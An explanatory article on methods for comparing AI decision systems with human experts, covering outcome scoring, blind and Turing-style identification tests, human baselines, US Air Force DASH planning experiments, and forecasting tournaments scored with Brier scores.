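# Comparing AI decision-makers with human experts: outcome scoring, blind head-to-head tests and their limits

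## Three questions a comparison with experts can answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or recommend decisions that trained people used to make, such as which drug a patient should take or whether a bank should grant a loan. Anyone considering such a system will want to know how it compares with the experts who do the work today. Evaluators can compare them in two main ways. In outcome scoring, they let the system and the experts decide and then check what happened. In blind judging, people judge the decisions without knowing who or what made each one.

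A *decision system* is an AI system that chooses or recommends an action. A program that only produces text or a prediction, such as an 8% risk of default, does not count, but one that recommends refusing the loan does. An *outcome* is what happened in the world after a decision, such as a patient recovering or a borrower defaulting. Where outcomes are slow or hard to observe, evaluators often score against a *reference standard*, the answer they treat as correct, such as a laboratory test or a diagnosis on which a panel has agreed. The AI's score means little without a *human baseline*, the measured performance of particular people under stated conditions. The baseline has to be more specific than "doctors", for example the scores of twelve second-year residents who had ten minutes per case and no colleague to ask.

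In blind judging, a *judge* is a person who rates or compares decisions. A courtroom official is always called a "court judge" here. *Blinding* means hiding from judges whether a human or an AI made a decision. In a *head-to-head test*, judges compare two answers to the same case, and the AI's *win rate* is the share of those comparisons it wins. Anyone who reports a win rate should also state how they counted ties.

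### Identification, preference and results

A comparison with experts can answer three questions. An *identification test* shows whether judges can tell the AI's decisions from the expert's, and a *preference test* shows whether judges prefer the AI's decisions. Finding out whether the AI's decisions lead to better results requires data on outcomes, or a reference standard that stands in for them. The three questions are easy to confuse because "indistinguishable from a specialist" sounds very much like "as good as a specialist".

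An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A 71-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia. A specialist writes a two-line plan for a common, narrow antibiotic and a review after 48 hours. The decision system writes most of a page, with a broader antibiotic, doses adjusted to her kidney function, a list of warning signs and a fallback drug. Ten physicians read both plans without being told who wrote which. Nine identify the system's plan, because none of their colleagues writes a page on pneumonia. Seven still prefer it, because it is thorough and covers bacteria that the narrow drug would miss.

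Suppose we could see how both plans turn out, which is impossible with a real patient. Under the specialist's plan, the woman's pneumonia clears and she goes home on the fifth day. Under the AI's plan, the pneumonia also clears, but the broad antibiotic disturbs her gut bacteria and she develops a second infection that keeps her in hospital for three weeks. The judges could tell the plans apart and preferred the AI's, but it led to a worse outcome.

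Small changes to the story can reverse any of these answers. If the specialist and the system both had to fill in the same short form, the number of correct guesses might fall from nine to five, which is what chance would give. If the narrow drug did not work on her infection, the system's plan might save her life, even if nobody liked it. A plan that works better on average over a thousand patients can still go badly for this one, so a single patient can't show whose plans get better results. A real hospital would also see only the outcome of the plan it chose.

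Published data also show that a human and an AI can give equally correct answers that are easy to tell apart. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave people short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each with a question about what a character thought or meant. They put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, two large language models (systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it). They then paired each AI answer with a human one, both with full marks. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still identify the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

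*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) examined the relation between imitation and performance across a wider set of tasks, including image captioning, word association and conversation. In 25,650 tests, 1,126 human judges and 10 AI judges assessed answers from 549 people and 26 AI models. How well a model passed as human correlated only minimally with its scores on standard performance measures. The models are now old and none of the tasks was expert work, but the finding is a reason not to infer ability from an imitation score.

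### Two lines of descent

Blind judging goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed an "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. Turing left much open, including what counts as success, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) sets out three possible thresholds. Turing's own was that judges should mistake the machine for a human 30% of the time. The more usual benchmark today is 50%, the rate expected if judges guessed. The strictest is a human baseline, which requires judges to take the AI for human as often as they take real people for human. One GPT-4 set-up reached 49.7%, so whether it passed depends on the threshold. It easily met the first, fell just short of the second, and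 missed the third, because real people scored above chance.

Scoring by outcomes has a separate origin. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical vs. Statistical Prediction*, which compared trained clinicians with mechanical rules at predicting human behaviour. He judged them by how good their predictions were, not by whether a rule sounded like a clinician. According to Farnam Street's *Do Algorithms Beat Us at Complex Decision Making?*, a popular account of this research, Meehl concluded that the rules did better, and with much simpler criteria. Later studies extended the result to the survival of cancer patients, credit risk, repeat offending and the price of Bordeaux wine. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who compiled this list, called such fields "low-validity environments", meaning that they contain a lot of uncertainty that no expert can remove. The result may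 not hold in fields where experts can learn from quick, clear feedback.

Farnam Street, drawing on a book by the journalist Michael Lewis, describes a study in which researchers at the Oregon Research Institute asked radiologists to rate 96 stomach ulcers on a seven-point scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. Without the doctors' knowledge, each ulcer appeared twice, in shuffled order. The doctors disagreed with one another, and each of them gave at least one ulcer two different ratings. A formula that gave equal weight to seven factors the doctors had named did better than the best of them. This account is third-hand, so the details deserve some caution. But if experts contradict themselves in this way, their score on one occasion is only a sample of what they might have scored, and an AI's narrow win could disappear if the experts took the test again.

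Sociologists have also adapted Turing's game to test something closer to expertise. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes two decades of work using it to see whether an outsider can pass as a member of a community. When researchers tried this with a language model and rock climbers, the model handled the slang and facts of climbing well but was much less convincing on fear and the discipline of training. This sort of test shows whether a candidate can talk like a practitioner, but not whether the candidate's advice is safe to follow.

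### Where identification tests stand

Language models can now pass a Turing test, at least when they are told how to act. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The judge chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen and then had to say which was the person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when prompted to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. It won 36% when given little more than the instruction to convince the judge that it was human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, and the far more capable GPT-4o won 21% with the short instruction, so similar win rates don't imply similar ability at other tasks.

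Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games, and GPT-5 with the slang persona again did slightly better than the real people. Segersven and Henttonen then ran a version in Finnish, a language with much less training data. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, but it did not. Of the 36 judges, 17 gave a correct final verdict, 16 gave a wrong one and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, a true accuracy of nearly two thirds would still fit the data.

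In other recent tests, however, people did much better than chance at telling humans from AI, both in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) and with the spoken dialogues of *Human or Machine?* (2026). In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, judges put live questions to a human and to GPT-3.5 and made no errors.

| Test | Setting | AI system | Human judges correct |
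|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Text, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | Text, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | Text, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Text in Finnish, no time limit | ChatGPT 5.2 | 47% (8% undecided) |
| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* | Group text chat | Several models | 72% |
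| *Human or Machine?* | Speech | Several systems | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Live text questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% |

The rows differ in too many ways to be ranked. Some of the gap probably comes from obvious clues such as length. In the group chats, the AI messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones, whereas in the Finnish prompt the model was instructed to match the length of the human's answer.

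Judges' beliefs about AI explain another part of the gap. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines write, so an AI can beat real people by matching the judges' idea of human writing more closely. In Finland, those ideas were out of date. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in 2 of them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem among 3,824 participants. Long answers had been a reliable sign of GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were not longer than human ones. People still treated length as a clue and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which did separate GPT-5's answers from human ones. Their sensitivity at identifying the AI's answer, on a scale where 0 means guessing, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5.

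Asking judges how much they know may not show evaluators who will judge accurately. In Jones and Bergen's games, neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did find an advantage for frequent users, but only with GPT-5 and only when judges had to pick out the AI's answer rather than the human's. The most plausible reading is that specific, current knowledge of how models write helps, and that general familiarity is a poor substitute.

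Some readers can tell apart texts that others cannot. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI detectors on 557 pairs of transcripts from the Jones and Bergen games. Human judges had identified 54.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and 89.4% for GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text. The transcripts therefore contained clues that most human judges missed. Both detectors are newer than the models they identified and may have been trained on similar text. In *Human or Machine?*, by contrast, the AI judges averaged 45%, far below the human judges.

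None of these tests involved a decision that anybody would act on. In a comparison with experts, the practical use of an identification test is to check blinding. A treatment plan keeps its style after the name is removed, and judges who recognise that a machine wrote it may rate it higher or lower for that reason. Evaluators should run this check with the same judges who give the preferences, because the result could be quite different for another group, or for the same group two years later.

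### Which design suits which decision

The right design depends on what the evaluator can find out after the decision.

**The outcome becomes known whatever anyone decides.** A storm, for example, comes or doesn't come regardless of the warning. Evaluators should then score the AI and the experts by outcomes on the same cases. Asking judges which warning they prefer adds little, except as a stopgap when the outcome is years away. Diagnosis also qualifies if every patient gets the confirming test, because an ulcer is malignant or benign whatever the radiologist wrote. It doesn't qualify if surgeons take tissue only from the ulcers that looked suspicious, because the other diagnoses then go unconfirmed by the test.

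**The outcome is known only for the option taken.** A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends, and a hospital learns how a patient does only on the treatment she received. Because of this problem, called *selective labels*, evaluators cannot simply use past records to see how the AI's different choices would have turned out. The most direct remedy is to randomly assign cases to the AI or the experts and compare the outcomes. Where that is unethical or too slow, evaluators have to rely on records and additional assumptions. Blind judging by experts can weed out dangerous treatment plans before any patient receives them, but it doesn't show which of the remaining plans works better.

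**Experts disagree about what a right answer is.** Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. The doctor admits one, who lives, and the other dies. These outcomes don't show whether the choice was right, which depends on how much weight age, chance of survival and order of arrival should carry. Blind judging suits such decisions best. Evaluators can run a preference test or a *delegation test*, in which judges say which decision-maker they would hand the decision to. Either way, they should also report *rater agreement*, which is how often judges given the same case reach the same verdict. A 60% win rate is a weak result if the judges split on every case.

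Disagreement alone does not put a decision in this last group. The Oregon radiologists disagreed widely, but about a fact that a laboratory test could settle, and a vote among them would have been a poor substitute for the test. Many real decisions also have to be split into separate questions first. In the pneumonia case, a reference standard can show whether the woman has pneumonia, and outcomes from randomly assigned patients can show which antibiotic works better. If she were close to death, experts might disagree about whether to treat the infection at all, for reasons that no laboratory result would remove.

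## Choosing the human experts and giving both sides the same conditions

In any study design, "better than experts" can only mean better than the people who took part, under the conditions they worked in. A system that beats hurried junior doctors may lose to specialists, or to the same junior doctors with more time. Evaluators should choose the experts and set each side's working conditions before anyone sees a case, because these choices can raise or lower the score the AI has to beat.

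### Who the experts are

"Expert" can mean many things. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI, and much of it applies to any human baseline. They want evaluators to state how many people took part, what their fields and qualifications are, and how the evaluators recruited them. The field matters because long experience in a neighbouring one may be of little use on the actual task.

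*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of how well language models use protein-design tools, had a baseline of 11 researchers with a PhD or at least five years' equivalent experience. The organisers checked CVs and publications and preferred people with hands-on experience of such tools. Only seven had it, so some of the others may have spent time learning the software. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of the results of scientific experiments, matched experts to questions in their own subfields. Without this matching, a biologist's poor guesses about physics would have lowered the baseline.

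Eleven people is a small group. If the scores of individual experts typically differ from their average by about 15 percentage points, the average of eleven experts is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and an AI that leads by 6 points has not clearly won. Giving the same eleven people more cases does not solve this, because another eleven might still have scored better or worse. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the length of tasks that language models can complete without writing out their reasoning, does not make clear how many people took part. It reports 733 attempts and 31 participation records, some of which may belong to the same person. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. Colleagues are easy to recruit, but they may be better or worse than the profession as a whole.

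Pay matters because bored or hurried experts score lower than they could. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report how they motivated people, for example with bonuses for high scores, and how long people spent on a typical question. A human baseline that is too low makes an AI look more dangerous than it is in tests of dangerous capabilities, and it makes a decision system look better than it is.

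Evaluators also have to choose whether to compare the AI with individual experts or with teams. If three experts are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. An AI that is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their majority vote. Colleagues often make the same mistakes, so a team usually gains less than this, but a hospital that decides hard cases in a meeting should still compare the AI with the group's decisions.

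The choice between average and best performers has a similar effect. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems plan machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each of eight tasks and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. The best of two or three attempts is partly luck, so this baseline is harder to beat than an average. Claude Opus 5.5 still beat it, reaching the same score with less than half the experts' computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). For one group of tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used a lower baseline, the average score of people who had worked on them for about eight hours. An AI can beat an average like this and still do worse than the best experts.

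### What each side gets

*Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) shows how unequal the conditions can become. A language model and freelancers from the job site Upwork each had to work out which features a client's software should have. The model got a single prompt that stated how many features to produce. The freelancers got an hour, and their instructions didn't give a number. The researchers told them to use their best guess if they had questions about the project, although this work normally involves weeks of discussion with the client. The researchers acknowledge how hard it was to create equal conditions, but the scores alone don't show that the freelancers had to work without these discussions, which are the most important part of the job.

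ABLE came closer to equal treatment. Its experts received the same instructions as the AI, apart from changes in format, and had one, four and two hours for the three tasks. In SciPredict, people and models answered every question twice, the second time after reading the same background material, so evaluators can see how much of a gap comes from missing knowledge. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts and the AI systems then had the same computing budget and used the same AI assistant to run their experiments. The assistant was not told whether it was working for a person or a machine.

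Both ABLE and TasteVal restricted the experts' use of AI. This keeps AI's contribution out of the human score, but the score may then reflect a way of working that many professionals have given up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes some people who had AI tools, and notes that their scores may be too high as a result. Either rule can be right, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the AI could replace today's staff should let the experts use the tools that staff use now.

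Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of system. In a variant of four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the AI how they would score its work, as is common in real research. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from slightly better than the experts to about half as efficient. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder variant, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better.

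Evaluators often leave out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In September 2025 the US Air Force held the third of its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). AI tools and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up plans for invented problems, such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans counted as "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. People took around 19 minutes and the AI took less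 than one.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, added several caveats. The problems were deliberately unfamiliar. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the scenario also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The organisers also deliberately put them under time pressure, which does not cause stress in software.

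Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but the winning tool used a far more convenient version of it. The company behind the tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use. People had to remember the briefing under pressure, and they forgot or misremembered parts of it.

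Neither account defines "viable" or reports who rated the plans, how many raters there were or how often they agreed. Neither mentions blinding, so the raters' expectations about AI may have affected the scores. Both also omit the number of problems and plans. A rounded 97% requires at least 29 plans, but if most of these answered only a few problems, one problem that the tool happened to handle well could account for much of the score.

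No single weakness among these obviously explains a gap as large as 49 points. The result is reasonable evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform hurried crews on problems the crews have not trained for, but poor evidence about experienced planners who use their own systems on familiar problems. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

### Two official accounts of DASH-2

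The Air Force had published much less impressive results from the previous experiment, in July 2025, in which tools had to match weapons to targets. A September press release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But within days of the release, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud.

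| | Press release and Ohlund | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accuracy on par with people | Plans not necessarily viable |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as human teams | 10, compared with 3 from people |
| Speed | 16 times faster | 8 seconds, compared with 16 minutes (120 times faster) |

The two statements about quality can both be true, because software that is as accurate as people may still be wrong half the time if the people are. The human crews in DASH-3 produced viable plans less than half the time. For DASH-2, the accounts give no human score. The differences in the other rows may come from different ways of counting, which the officials do not explain. For example, Ohlund gives the figure of 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) without describing what he timed.

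Large numbers of options can also hide errors. According to the release, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and one tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. A tool that produced 6,000 solutions with 70% validity would leave somebody to find 1,800 invalid ones. The release also states that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, but the changed version did not take part.

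The tools also had help that isn't reflected in their scores. DefenseScoop's reporter, who watched part of the event, found developers sitting beside the military staff during practice runs and improving their software from the staff's comments. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it means the developers had advice from the kind of people their tools were about to be compared with, some of whom had little training in the other services' weapons.

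### The best of several systems

The headline figure for DASH-3 is for the best tool, whereas the human figure covers the crews in general. Reporting only the best tool's result exaggerates how good that tool is, even if nobody cheats.

Suppose six tools each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 20 problems. Each gets 16 right on average, but luck spreads the scores. A given tool has a 79.4% chance of getting 17 or fewer right, so the chance that all six do is 0.794⁶, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, at least one tool gets 18 or more right. More generally, if F(k) is the chance that one tool gets k or fewer right, the chance that the best of the six does is F(k)⁶. Applying this to every possible score gives the winner an average of 18.1 right answers, or about 90%, but a buyer can expect it to get only 80% of new problems right.

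This calculation assumes that the tools' errors are independent. If the tools all fail on the same problems, their scores are closer together and the winner gains less from luck. The effect also shrinks with more problems and grows with more tools. Developers can produce the same effect with a single AI system by trying several versions or prompts and publishing only the best result.

Luck of this kind cannot fully explain the DASH-3 result. According to Henley, seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force. If all seven tools had been right only 48% of the time, like the human crews, the chance of any of them getting at least 19 of 20 independent problems right would be less than one in 10,000. But the accounts don't give the other tools' scores, and some of those tools may have been no better than the crews. The claim that "AI outperformed human planners" is therefore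 about one tool, which the Air Force did not name.

The remedy is to choose the winning system on one set of cases and measure it on another. Evaluators should also publish the scores of all the systems they tested. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later event in which competing applications could run in a single government-owned testing environment. That should make the tools easier to compare with one another, but it doesn't improve the human baseline.

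### What experts know that the record leaves out

A simple way to equalise information is to give both sides the same written record. This suits an AI that has only the record to use, but it stops experts from gathering information themselves, as they do at work. An emergency doctor can ask a bleeding patient whether she takes blood thinners, see that she looks worse than her test results suggest, or ring her daughter. In a test on paper, the doctor has only what somebody else wrote down. An AI that wins such a test has made better use of the record, but it might still make worse decisions about patients than a doctor who can see them.

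*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to detect whether experts know something that is missing from the data an algorithm uses. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because experts can have such knowledge and still make more mistakes than the algorithm. Suppose the outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where X is in the record and U is not. The algorithm sees only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but notes only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent. The algorithm may predict better overall, even though the expert knows something about U that no algorithm limited to X could learn.

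Alur and colleagues therefore check whether the expert's prediction, Ŷ, still helps to predict Y for someone who already knows X. Their starting assumption is that it does not, which statisticians write as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The test works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
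3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the whole procedure many times with new coin tosses.
4. See how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If experts know nothing beyond the record, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. If it nearly always hurts, the experts can tell apart cases that look the same on paper.

The case study in *Auditing for Human Expertise* covers 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. It compares doctors' admission decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple risk score calculated from nine facts about the patient. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% turned out to need urgent treatment or had another bad outcome that would justify admission. By that standard, 55% of the doctors' decisions were right. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been right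 66% of the time, but it would have caught slightly fewer of the patients who needed admission (97%, compared with 99% for the doctors).

The rule was more accurate than the doctors. Alur and colleagues then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors, and in 42 of the 44 it would have added errors. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if swaps were equally likely to add or remove errors, so the doctors clearly knew something that the score did not include.

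The test does not show how much this knowledge is worth, or whether another algorithm could acquire it. An algorithm that was also given the medication list might pick up the information about blood thinners. The method also assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty, because being in hospital can change what happens to a patient. The problem is smaller here than it might be elsewhere, because a different specialist in these hospitals usually decided on urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back.

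A positive result is a reason to test the expert and the algorithm together. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm an organisation could realistically use. Comparing the two separately doesn't answer that question, whichever performs better.

### When equal conditions are the wrong ones

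Identical conditions can also handicap the AI. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a distinction between performance and competence. A low score may reflect how evaluators set the task rather than a lack of ability. TasteVal gave people and AI the same computing budget, but an average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could pay for about 30 AI attempts and keep the best, or let the AI run for much longer.

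Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether one of their rules handicapped the AI. The rule required it to describe each experiment to a separate assistant instead of writing the code itself. When they let Claude Opus 4.8 write the code too, its efficiency relative to the experts was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the normal rules. The rule does not seem to have held the model back, although the estimates are too uncertain to exclude a moderate effect.

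A broader objection to carefully equalised tests is that patients outside them don't get an expert working under those conditions. A patient who arrives at three in the morning gets whoever is on duty. The emergency doctors' 55% comes from routine care, so for a hospital that wants fewer unnecessary admissions it is a more useful baseline than the score of a rested specialist with an hour per case. Where there is no specialist, the fair comparison may be with a general practitioner or a three-month wait.

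Ohlund defended the stress in DASH-3 because he wanted the crews to work in a realistic environment. If crews will really face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, 48% may be a fair estimate of what they would achieve. But then the AI has to work under realistic conditions too. In a real operation, the winning tool might have to handle untidy spreadsheets, and the crews would have their usual networks and data.

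Evaluators who want to measure ability should give both sides the best conditions they can reasonably arrange. Those who want to know what would change if the AI took over should test each side under its ordinary working conditions. Comparing an AI at its best with people on a bad day serves neither purpose, and DASH-3 came close to doing that.

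## Running a tournament scored by results

A comparison is simplest when everyone answers the same questions and the results will become known whatever anyone decides. Forecasting tournaments meet both conditions. Participants give probabilities for future events, such as a cut in interest rates, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A tournament tests only prediction, but many decisions depend on predictions.

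Organisers need questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as a weak example. It is better to ask whether a particular NASA temperature record will rank 2027 as the warmest year, because the record will settle it.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper describing a large forecasting test of the same name, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Some publications use an older version that doubles these numbers, so two sources may use different scales.

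One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Suppose Ana says 20% and Ben says 40%. If OpenAI doesn't file, Ana scores 0.2² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.4² = 0.16. If it does, Ana scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Ben scores 0.6² = 0.36.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If Ana believes that the chance is q but reports p, her expected score is

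q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and Ana can't change it. The second is zero only if p = q, meaning that she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, Ana would do better by exaggerating, because her honest forecast of 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would have 0.30.

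Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. When the whole prize goes to the winner, a forecaster who is behind may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities. Organisers can reduce this temptation by sharing the prize in proportion to points.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an AI's average Brier score is 0.01 better than the experts', and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is 0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.15/√n. The interval excludes zero only if n is greater than (1.96 × 0.15/0.01)², or about 860.

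Even with 860 questions, an evaluator would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.01, because luck makes the measured lead smaller than the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,760 questions.

Most tournaments are far smaller. Under the same assumptions, the interval is about 0.03 on either side with 99 questions and 0.04 with 50. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposed test of AI forecasters, describes the statistical power of its 50-round design as marginal. It also lists 2024 ForecastBench scores of 0.121 for members of the public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That gap is 0.025, so a tournament with 50 questions could easily fail to distinguish superforecasters from the public.

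Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose ten questions concern the oil price, shipping and inflation after the outbreak of the same war. A forecaster who misjudges how long the war will last may get all ten wrong because of that one mistake. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences within each group have a correlation of ρ, n questions provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 860 questions are equivalent to only about 230 independent ones.

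### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs FutureEval, a project that compares AI systems with human forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters, known as Pros, by mid-2027.

In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The bots had to forecast without human help. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus then combined the Pros' forecasts into a team forecast and did the same for ten bots. It picked the bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so that it wasn't choosing and measuring them on the same questions.

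*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores for every season with a Pro team. The scores use Metaculus's own scoring rule, in which zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Statistically clear win for Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
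| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95% interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025. The bots have clearly closed most of the gap, but it is harder to show that they have closed all of it. For the summer, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly six points on either side of the average. An organisation willing to accept a shortfall of up to five points could be satisfied with the spring result but not the summer one, even though the summer average is closer to zero.

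These figures are for a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. The Pros also did better as individuals than you would expect from the team scores. Nine of the ten finished above every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

A participant's individual rank depends partly on how many questions it answered. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, which would have put it fifth, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus ranks by total points so that no one can win with a few lucky forecasts. This is sensible, but judging a bot's accuracy also requires its average score and the interval around it.

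### The cup that an AI won

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

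The cup is weaker evidence than the Pro tournaments. It had hundreds of entrants, but not necessarily the best human forecasters, and the humans shared a prize of only $5,000. The summer 2025 cup had just 60 questions. If the 2026 cup was a similar size, several of the leading entrants could easily have finished in a different order. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written during the cup by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

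The scoring also favoured participants who were close to the right answer for longest. A bot can forecast every question on the day it opens and update whenever news arrives, which most people can't do alongside a job. This is an advantage for an organisation that needs constant monitoring, but the scoring exaggerates the AI's lead for one that needs a single careful forecast.

Trading profits are even harder to interpret. The Hindustan Times describes a Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. But traders choose their own questions and stakes, so nobody else faced the same test. The return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, a few will do extremely well partly by luck.

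### ForecastBench and its frozen baseline

When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence that the superforecasters were better. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16, which are compatible with either parity or a modest human lead.

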